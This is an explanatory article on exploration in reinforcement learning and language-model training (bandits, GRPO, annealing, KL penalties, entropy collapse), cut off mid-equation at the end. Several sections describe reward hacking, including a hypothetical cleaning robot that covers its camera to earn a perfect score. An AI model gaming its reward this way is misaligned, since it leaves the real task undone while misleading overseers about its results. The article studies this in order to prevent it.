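# Exploration in reward-driven training and its consequences for safety

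## Why learning from reward requires exploration

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward only covers what the system did, so it must sometimes try options that don't currently look best to find out whether they are better. Researchers call this exploration, and they call choosing the option that looks best so far exploitation. Exploration matters for safety because the system can do damage while it tries things out, and because it may find behaviour that earns a high reward without accomplishing the intended task.

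The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning. At each step, the learner observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The policy, here usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward, often with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a program that learns chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

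### One unlucky pull

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which exploration matters. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces it to a 1952 paper by Robbins. The name comes from slot machines. A player faces several arms, each with its own unknown average payout, and in each round pulls one and sees what it pays. The player has no changing states to track. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who chooses among treatments and sees how the patient responds to the chosen one, but not how the patient would have responded to the others.

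The usual yardstick is regret, the gap between what the best arm would have paid on average and what the learner's choices paid on average, added up over all rounds:

Regret after T rounds = T × (mean payout of the best arm) − (sum of the mean payouts of the arms the learner pulled)

Regret accumulates over all rounds, so it includes the loss from every poor choice, not only from a poor final answer. Under a good method, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

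The same textbook shows how a purely greedy learner fails this test. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 3/4 and it is the better arm. The learner pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the first pull of arm 2 gives 0, and the learner pulls arm 1 from then on. Arm 1's average stays at 1/2 because its reward never varies, and arm 2's average stays at 0 because the learner never pulls it again. Compared with pulling arm 2, the learner loses an average of 1/4 per round, or about 250 over a thousand rounds.

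The chance of getting stuck is at least one in four. Even after a lucky first pull, a run of zeros can bring arm 2's average below 1/2. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the total chance of getting stuck is 1/3 if the learner breaks ties in favour of arm 2.

The greedy rule fails because of partial feedback, meaning that the learner sees only the results of its own choices. If every round revealed the payouts of both arms, the learner's average for arm 2 would soon become accurate and the rule would work well. With partial feedback, a learner can hold a false belief indefinitely, as long as the belief keeps it from collecting the evidence against it.

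Greedy play sometimes works well. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that when rewards are 0 or 1, a greedy learner never returns to an arm whose first pull fails. But the paper also proves that when there are very many arms, greedy play on a randomly chosen subset of them has near-optimal regret. Losing a few good arms matters less when there are so many. Methods that explore also lose some reward, since regret in the standard version of the problem must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

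### How a language model learns from reward

Yang and colleagues describe text generation in the same terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) produced so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward is usually zero until the response is complete. Each action adds the chosen token to the end of the text, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. All the variety among attempts at a prompt therefore comes from the random choice of tokens, at least when the model only writes text and does not use outside tools.

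In each training step, the model samples one or more complete attempts, called rollouts, at each prompt in a batch, and each rollout gets a score. The score may come from a reward model, a separate network trained on human or AI judgements of which of two outputs is better. It may also come from a program that checks the final answer or runs a test suite, which is called a verifiable reward. Some developers prompt another language model to score the rollouts. The model's weights are then updated to make the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable.

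Most current methods for that update are policy-gradient methods, which can reliably reinforce a good action only after the policy has tried it. The update averages over the actions the policy took, weighting each action's term by the return that followed. An action the policy never samples contributes no term. Its probability can still change, because probabilities sum to one and lowering one action's probability raises the others, but nothing directs that change towards the good actions among them.

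Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is one of the two methods that dominate current practice, and much of the research on exploration in language models builds on it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to the other, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second network of comparable size to predict how well the policy will do. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares rollouts with one another. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and rollout i receives the advantage

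Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

When the reward is a single score for the whole response, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including tokens that had no effect on whether the response succeeded. A clipping rule limits how much one update can increase the training objective by changing a token's probability. An optional KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference model, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations leave it out.

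With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives these advantages in a group of sixteen:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare outcome gets a large advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias in the method, because dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. One success among fifteen failures gets the same advantage whether it is a real solution or a trick that fooled the checker.

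The top and bottom rows of the table show groups that provide no learning signal. If all the rewards in a group are identical, each reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Every advantage is then zero, and the reward does not change the policy. Only the KL penalty, where developers use one, still has an effect, and it carries no information about the task.

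Such groups are common on hard prompts. If each rollout has an independent 1% chance of success, a group of sixteen contains no success about 85% of the time, and a group of sixty-four about 53% of the time. As with the unlucky pull, the policy gives the better behaviour some probability, but training does not reinforce it because it did not appear in the sample. Larger groups help but require more computation, and they help much less once the policy has narrowed so far that its rollouts are nearly identical.

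*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The sampling temperature was 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. The reward combined checks for correctness and format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt. The developers skipped the usual first stage of imitating human-written solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. The result is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show how the model would have performed had that stage been included.

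### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The learner does not observe the designers' true objective, which is what they want from the system. Training instead optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for that objective. For example, a test suite is a proxy for working software, and a reward model is a proxy for the judgement of the people whose comparisons it was trained on. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective.

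Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. If no two policies in the set are related this way, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

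Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two scores 0, even though cleaning those two has twice the true reward. This reversal makes the pair of reward functions hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it never ranks one combination of rooms above another with a higher true reward, so an incomplete proxy can be safe.

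That safety depends on the robot behaving deterministically. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so nine times in ten, has an expected score of 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. When policies can vary continuously and two such sums rank them differently, some small change always raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds if the set contains only policies close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly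 deterministic and explore a little.

Almost every practical proxy is hackable on this definition, so the label is a weak predictor. The theorem establishes that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not whether training will find such a change. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and suggest weighting hackability by the probability that optimisation reaches the policies involved. That probability depends largely on how the learner explores.

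*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this test because it covers only proxies that someone might reasonably have chosen to optimise. It is also closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training made the system worse.

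DeepSeek's developers kept neural reward models out of the training on reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale runs. They did use reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that training with them for longer could lead to hacking.

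### Harm during the search and harm that the search finds

Exploration raises two separate safety questions. The first is how much harm a learner does while trying things out, and the second is whether it finds harmful behaviour that training then reinforces. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early agenda for the field, discusses the first as safe exploration and the second as reward hacking, and illustrates both with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision.

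Letting a cleaning robot try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is dangerous even if the reward is perfect. The attempt scores badly, so training makes it rarer, but the robot may already have burned down the office. If a flawed reward gives the robot a high score when it disables its own vision, a single trial does almost no damage, but training reinforces the behavior until the robot no longer cleans. Limits on what the robot may do during training can keep the mop out of the socket, but they don't fix the flawed reward. Correcting the reward removes the benefit of disabling vision, though the robot could still try the socket for the first time.

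How much each danger matters depends on the setting. When a language model answers mathematics questions in training, a bad rollout is text that gets a low score and has no direct effect outside training, so nearly all of the concern is about what training reinforces. When rollouts include actions on real computers or machinery, those actions can do harm during training.

Harmful behaviour that the reward reinforces can be a local or a global optimum, and further exploration affects the two differently. An unsafe local optimum scores higher on the proxy reward than any similar behaviour, but some safe, less similar behaviour scores higher still, so wider exploration can lead the learner out of it. An unsafe global optimum has the highest score of any behaviour, so wider exploration makes the learner more likely to find it. Preventing this requires a better reward or limits on what the learner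 may do.

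## Random choice and the acceptance of worse options

The simplest way to help a greedy learner that gets stuck is to add randomness. Epsilon-greedy and softmax choice make a learner pick some options at random. Simulated annealing lets a search move to a candidate that scores worse than the current one. All three use only the proxy reward, so they have no built-in tendency towards safe behaviour.

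### Epsilon-greedy choice

An epsilon-greedy learner with K options repeats three steps:

1. With probability ε, it picks one of the K options uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks the option with the highest average reward so far.
2. It observes the reward.
3. It updates that option's average.

In the earlier bandit example, one arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4. With ε = 0.1, the learner pulls each arm in at least 5% of rounds, whatever the averages are. If the first pull of the better arm is unlucky, the learner still returns to that arm about once every twenty rounds, and its average recovers. But the learner also keeps pulling the worse arm in 5% of rounds, even after it has good estimates. Each of those pulls loses 1/4 on average, which adds up to about 12.5 per thousand rounds. This is far less than the 250 that the stuck greedy learner loses,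 but regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so designers usually lower ε over time.

The random picks don't depend on anything the learner has found out. An option that has failed disastrously a hundred times has the same chance, ε/K, of being picked at random as one that is nearly the best. An epsilon-greedy cleaning robot would therefore keep putting the wet mop in the electrical socket. Random picks are also a poor way to find strategies that take several steps. Suppose the learner has four actions at each step, and a better strategy begins with five particular actions that all look bad at first. With ε = 0.1, each of these actions has a probability of 0.025, and the learner takes all five in a row about once in a hundred million attempts.

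### Softmax choice

Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, makes the probability of an option depend on how good it looks:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/T)

Here Q(a) is the average reward of option a so far, and T is the temperature. At a very high temperature all options are about equally likely, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy. With accurate estimates of 1/2 and 3/4 for the two arms, the learner picks the better one 56% of the time at T = 1, 92% at T = 0.1 and over 99% at T = 0.05. Temperature has the same units as reward, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing T by ten. A learner that explores well at one reward scale may therefore be almost greedy at another if T stays the same.

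Softmax choice rarely repeats an action with a terrible record, and does so less often than epsilon-greedy choice. But it gives an estimate from one observation the same weight as an estimate from a thousand. After the unlucky first pull, the worse arm's average is 1/2 and the better arm's is 0. At T = 0.1, the learner then picks the better arm with probability 0.7%, or about once every 150 rounds, while the epsilon-greedy learner picks it about once every twenty.

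Language models use softmax choice for every token. The network computes a number for each possible next token, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to one.

### The Metropolis rule

Many problems have too many options for a learner to keep an average for each. A search can instead hold one candidate at a time and try small changes to it. Hill climbing, the simplest version, moves from the current candidate to a better neighbour and repeats this until no neighbour is better. Collet and Rennard (2006) explain in *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* that it stops at the first peak it reaches, even if a much higher one lies across a valley.

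The Metropolis rule allows the search to cross valleys. Metropolis and colleagues devised it in 1953 to simulate a collection of atoms at a given temperature, and it gives the probability of accepting a proposed move:

- If the new candidate scores at least as well as the current one, accept it.
- If it scores worse by an amount D, accept it with probability exp(−D/T).

Simulated annealing applies this rule while the temperature falls. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, in *Simulated Annealing*, credit Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1983) and Černý (1985) with the method, which takes its name from the slow cooling of a solid into a low-energy structure. Written for a reward to be maximised, the algorithm is:

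1. Start with some candidate and a high temperature.
2. Propose a random neighbour of the current candidate.
3. Accept or reject it by the Metropolis rule.
4. Lower the temperature slightly and return to step 2.

In a simple example, three behaviours in a row, A, B and C, have proxy rewards of 5, 3 and 10. The search can move only between neighbours, so it must go through B to get from A to C. Hill climbing that starts at A stays there because B scores lower.

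Under the Metropolis rule, the step from A to B has D = 2. Suppose the search proposes a move to the left or the right with equal probability, and stays where it is if the move would leave the row. When at A, it then proposes B as often as it proposes A when at B. If T stays fixed, the shares of time that the search spends at each behaviour settle to what physicists call the Gibbs distribution, in which each share is proportional to exp(reward/T). At those shares, the search moves between any two neighbours equally often in each direction. For example, A's share is exp(2/T) times B's, but the search accepts a proposed step down from A only exp(−2/T) times as often as a proposed step up from B.

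| Temperature | Chance of accepting A to B | Long-run share of A | Long-run share of C | Average steps from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 23% | 62% | 8 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 7% | 90% | 13 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.7% | 99% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 220 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 88,000 |

At a low temperature, the search spends nearly all of its time at C in the long run, but it takes very long to get there. At T = 0.2, a thousand-step run that starts at A has only about a 1% chance of reaching C. At a high temperature, the search crosses valleys quickly but does not stay at C. Annealing is meant to provide both benefits by letting the search cross valleys while the temperature is high and settle once it is low.

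### Cooling schedules

How slowly must the temperature fall for the search to end at the highest score? Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, gave the exact condition. For any behaviour that is not globally best, find the route to a global optimum that requires the smallest drop below the starting score, and call that drop the depth. Let d* be the largest depth of any local optimum that is not global. If the temperature T(t) falls to zero, the probability that the search is at a global optimum tends to one if and only if

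Σ_t exp(−d*/T(t)) = ∞

Each term is roughly the chance of escaping the deepest trap at step t. If the sum is infinite, the search never stops escaping. If it is finite, the escapes eventually stop, and the search may be left in a trap. For the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), the condition reduces to c ≥ d*.

In the A-B-C example, d* is 2. With c = 2, the chance of accepting the step from A to B at time t is 1/(1 + t), and these chances add up to infinity. With c = 1, the chance is 1/(1 + t)², and the sum is finite. About 72% of runs that start at A under this faster schedule never leave it, however long they last.

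The slower schedule is impractical even for three behaviours. With c = 2, the temperature reaches 0.5 after about 54 steps, 0.2 after 22,000 and 0.1 after 485 million. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) analyses the corresponding problem for continuous search spaces. Under a logarithmic schedule with constant E, the probability of still being more than ε below the best score shrinks roughly as t^(−ε/E), provided E is large enough for the landscape. If E is ten times ε, halving that probability takes about a thousand times as long.

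Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis give such guarantees little weight. A plain random walk also visits a global optimum eventually, and over very long times its bound on the chance of missing one is better than annealing's. The constants in these bounds are often larger than the number of candidates, so the bounds can't be used to show that annealing beats checking every candidate in turn. They also found no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature over time instead of holding it at one well-chosen value.

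Practitioners therefore cool much faster, usually by multiplying the temperature by a fixed factor at each step. The sum in Hajek's condition is then finite, so the guarantee no longer holds. Support for this faster cooling has to come from experiments, and Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report mixed results. On the problem of splitting a network into two parts with few links between them, annealing beat the best traditional methods by at most about 5% when both had the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, it beat repeated runs of simple local search but consistently lost to a specialised algorithm.

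### An unsafe local optimum and an unsafe global one

Cooling speed decides how often a run from A ends at C. Suppose each run starts at T = 2, cools by a fixed percentage at every step and continues until it no longer moves:

| Search from A | Ends at A | Ends at C |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 100% | 0% |
| Annealing, cooling by 10% per step | 58% | 42% |
| Annealing, cooling by 1% per step | under 2% | over 98% |

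Now suppose that A is unsafe and C is safe. For example, a cleaning robot might push rubbish under the carpet (A) or take it to the bin (C). A robot learning to use the bin does worse at first, because in behaviour B it spills some of the rubbish on the way. Accepting worse options makes training safer in this case, especially when cooling is slow. Hill climbing always produces the unsafe robot, fast cooling produces it in 58% of runs, and slow cooling almost never does.

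If we reverse the labels, A is the robot that uses the bin, and B is one that fumbles with the camera and neglects the floor. C is one that has learned to cover its camera, which the reward counts as a perfectly clean room. The percentages stay the same, but hill climbing is now the only safe method in the table. In more than 98% of runs, slow cooling produces the robot that covers its camera. Hajek's theorem guarantees that the search reaches the highest proxy reward, which in this case is the exploit.

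The designers can't tell from the proxy reward which case they are in, because in both cases the reward stays at 5 for a while, dips to 3 and then climbs to 10. To distinguish the cases, they need evidence from outside the reward, such as observations of what the robot does.

Two practices make the reversed case worse. Lowering the temperature late in a run raises the share of C from 62% at T = 5 to 99% at T = 1, so a search that reached the exploit partly by chance later settles there. Users of annealing also keep a record of the best candidate seen so far, as Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis recommend, so a single visit to C is enough for the search to return it at the end.

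Poor search offers weak protection against an unsafe global optimum. The protection lasts only until someone uses a better optimiser, runs the same one for longer or starts it on the other side of the valley. Poor search also blocks safe improvements as effectively as unsafe ones.

### A KL penalty acts as a temperature

The quantity exp(reward/T) also appears when developers train a language model with a KL penalty. The penalty's reference policy is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Write y for a complete response, r(y) for its reward, π(y) for the probability that the policy gives it and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference. Training then aims to maximise

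J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

The best policy has a closed form. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

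r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Putting this expression for r(y) into J(π) cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So J(π) is highest when π = π*. The optimal policy's probabilities are the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

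If the reference policy is uniform, meaning it gives every response the same probability, this is the Gibbs distribution with β in place of T. A policy choosing among A, B and C would then choose C 62% of the time at β = 5 and 99% of the time at β = 1, as in the annealing example. A penalty with a uniform reference is also equivalent to an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across its choices.

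Real reference policies are far from uniform, and that changes the numbers a great deal. Suppose the reference chooses A with probability 0.899, B with 0.1 and C with only 0.001:

| β | Optimal share of C, uniform reference | Optimal share of C, reference gives C 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 99% | 14% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Behaviour C, which the reference policy rarely shows, stays rare under a strong penalty even though it has twice the reward of the usual behaviour, A. Developers rely on this effect when they use the penalty to guard against errors in a reward model. But C becomes common abruptly as the penalty weakens. It overtakes A when β falls below about 0.74, and halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises its share from 14% to 96%. The penalty also does not depend on why C scores well, so it holds back a rare and better solution as much as a rare exploit.

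High temperature therefore has different effects in the two settings. In annealing, a search at high temperature visits all the states it can reach almost equally often. Under a KL penalty, a high β pulls the policy back toward the reference model. If the reference model puts most of its probability on a few outputs, raising β makes the policy explore less.

### Where the analogy with annealing fails

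The formula for π* describes the best policy under the penalty, but not how training reaches it. Training works differently from annealing, which proposes a new candidate, compares its score with the old one's, and accepts or rejects it. Policy-gradient training updates the policy without an accept-or-reject step. If an update makes the policy worse, the algorithm doesn't reverse it, and no rule of the form exp(−D/T) governs how often updates make the policy worse. The randomness comes from which rollouts the policy samples.

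The annealing search holds one behaviour at a time and must pass through B to reach C. A policy gives some probability to all three at once, so it can produce C on one attempt and A on the next without ever becoming a policy that mostly does B. The valley between A and C may not matter at all, but a low probability of C does, because training can reinforce C only in groups of rollouts that contain it. At a probability of 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of sixteen rollouts do.

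A valley can still matter if C is a skill the policy can't perform by luck. If the only way to learn C is to practise a clumsy version that scores 3, each update makes the clumsy version less likely, and the policy stays with A. Annealing would sometimes accept the temporary loss. Policy-gradient training has no mechanism for doing so, apart from the noise in its samples.

Lowering β doesn't solve this problem either. It makes C a more attractive endpoint for training but doesn't change the current policy's chance of sampling C. The rollout sampling temperature does change that chance. Developers who want to encourage or discourage exploration therefore have two separate settings, and raising one can counteract raising the other.

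### Metropolis sampling of text

An accept-or-reject step works well when the candidate is a single piece of text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used one to get better answers from language models without further training. They score each text x by p(x), the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and aim to draw texts with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1. This favours texts that already have a high probability under the model, and corresponds to a temperature of 1/α for the text as a whole.

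Lowering the temperature token by token is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole texts. In a variant of the paper's example, one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, token-by-token sampling gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the second is chosen more often. Sampling whole texts gives them weights of 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first is chosen more often, and it leads to the single most likely answer. The difference matters in reasoning, where a likely opening may lead only to weak continuations.

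Computing the exact probabilities would require a sum over every possible text, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis approach:

1. The model extends its text by a block of up to 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position in everything written so far, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
3. It accepts the rewritten text x′ in place of x with probability min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)}.
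4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times before adding the next block.

The factor with q corrects for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others. The remaining factor is the Metropolis rule with log p(x) as the score and T = 1/α. The main experiments used α = 4, so without this correction the sampler would accept a text half as likely as the current one with probability 1/16.

The comparison includes ordinary sampling, token-by-token sampling at low temperature and versions of the same models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks:

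| Model and test | Ordinary | Low temperature | Metropolis | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On mathematics with the Qwen model, low temperature alone accounts for about 19 of the 25 points gained. The large lead over GRPO in the last row is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because training on mathematics had made the model in that row worse at programming. Still, whole-text sampling beat low-temperature sampling in all four rows. On MATH500, Karan and Du put its token use at 8.84 times that of ordinary sampling.

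The procedure uses the model's own probability as a proxy for correctness and never checks whether an answer is right. Karan and Du acknowledge that maximising this probability is not necessarily best for reasoning. As α grows without limit, the sampler accepts only texts that are more likely than the current one, which is hill climbing. Karan and Du got the best accuracy at α = 4, although the results changed little above α = 2. They cite an earlier method by Faria and colleagues (2024) that applies the same kind of rewriting to machine translation but uses an external reward to accept or reject texts. With a learned reward, the sampler would also favour texts that the reward scores too highly. However, the model's weights would stay the same, so finding one such text would not make finding another more likely, whereas in training it would.

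Ten rewrites per block is very few, and the sampler is prone to getting stuck as the search at A did. A solution often depends on one early decision, such as the choice of proof strategy, as Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) point out in *Reasoning with Sampling*. If that decision comes at token 30 of a 3,000-token solution, a random cut falls early enough to change it only about 1% of the time. The other rewrites change details within the same approach. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also report that the standard sampler uses a lot of compute and is slow to move between alternatives.

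As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose changing which moves the sampler tries while keeping the temperature the same. Their sampler cuts the text where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. They hypothesize that these are the points of decision. To test this, they rewrote solutions sixteen times from each of several positions. The share of distinct final answers was 0.63 after cuts at large rises in uncertainty and 0.47 after cuts at small ones. The new sampler raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 from 67.4% to 71.9%, but that of Qwen3-8B-Base only from 79.5% to 80.2%. In the A-B-C example, the equivalent change would be to let the search propose C directly from A.

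Hu and Zhu (2026), in *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, added cooling to Karan and Du's sampler, lowering the temperature from 0.90 to 0.25 by a constant factor per step. They tested three models with fewer than four billion parameters on 400 short stories in which the model must infer a character's beliefs from the character's actions. In half of the stories, the character misses an important event and so holds a false belief. With greedy decoding, the models answered 57.5% to 86% of the true-belief questions correctly but only 40% to 46.5% of the false-belief questions, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers offered.

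Hu and Zhu report that annealing gave the best combined results, with the largest gains on false beliefs. They compared it with fixed temperatures of 0.90 and 0.25, the two ends of the schedule, so neither end alone explains the improvement. They did not test a fixed temperature in between, which might have done as well, so it remains unclear whether cooling has any advantage over one well-chosen temperature, a question Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis raised decades earlier. Hu and Zhu also found that some correct answers under the other methods came from incoherent reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that rainfall had opened a valve and then concluded that the valve must have been open before the rain.

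A search can also run at several temperatures at once. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with parallel samplers and regularly proposes swaps of text between samplers at neighbouring temperatures. If the hotter sampler holds the more likely text, the swap is always accepted. Otherwise, the probability of acceptance falls as the difference in log-probability or the gap between the two temperatures grows. In the A-B-C example, a search at T = 5 reaches C in about 8 steps, and a swap can then move C to a search at T = 0.2, which would have taken 88,000 steps to reach it alone.

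With the model Qwen3-8B, this method solved 78.3% of the problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition. A single sampler with the same token budget solved 75.3%, and the same set of samplers without swaps solved 76.7%. Those two years contain 60 problems, so the differences amount to one or two problems. The evidence for swapping is somewhat stronger than these small differences suggest, because Theodoropoulos and colleagues found a gain in every comparison of runs with and without swaps, on two models and three tests. To store intermediate results, four samplers needed nearly four times as much memory as one.

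## Entropy and the narrowing of language models during training

A language model explores by randomly sampling tokens, so what it can discover depends on how widely it spreads probability over them. Reinforcement learning tends to shrink that spread early in training, often to almost nothing, which researchers call entropy collapse.

### Token entropy

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability p(v) to every possible next token v. The entropy of that choice is

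H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms and only four possible tokens, it takes these values:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 |

The policy entropy that researchers track during training is an average over all positions in many rollouts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average entropy of about 0.25 at the start of training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07 has about the same entropy. Entropy differs greatly between positions, because many tokens only complete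 a word or a formula, while a few determine which step the solution takes next.

### Why reinforcing successes lowers entropy

Suppose the model is at a position with probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and any of the four tokens can lead to a correct answer. Entropy then falls as follows:

1. The policy samples the likely token seven times as often as any one of the others, so most successful rollouts contain it.
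2. The update makes the tokens in successful rollouts more probable. If it multiplies the odds of the likely token by 1.65, that token's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.79.
3. The other tokens lose probability, and entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.74.
4. In the next round the policy samples the other tokens less often, so fewer of their successes reach the update.

The same push on one of the unlikely tokens would raise entropy to 1.01. So training can widen a policy when a rare token succeeds or a likely one fails. But a policy seldom samples rare tokens, and it samples them even less often as it narrows. If the probability of an alternative approach in each rollout falls from 10% to 1%, the share of groups of sixteen rollouts that contain it falls from 81% to 15%.

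A correctness reward does not prevent this narrowing, because a correct answer gets the same score whether the policy has one way to reach it or five. Even when two approaches succeed equally often, chance successes during training shift the policy towards one of them, and the reward does not correct the shift.

A small training set makes entropy collapse worse. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much lower entropy in models trained on a few examples from a field than in models trained on many. They attribute this to the models rapidly overfitting to a few of their own solutions. Mixing in general questions that required only common sense kept entropy higher.

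### The covariance account

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give this argument a mathematical form. A token's logit is the number from which the softmax formula computes its probability. If an update changes the logit of each token a by a small amount Δz(a), entropy changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p(a), Δz(a))

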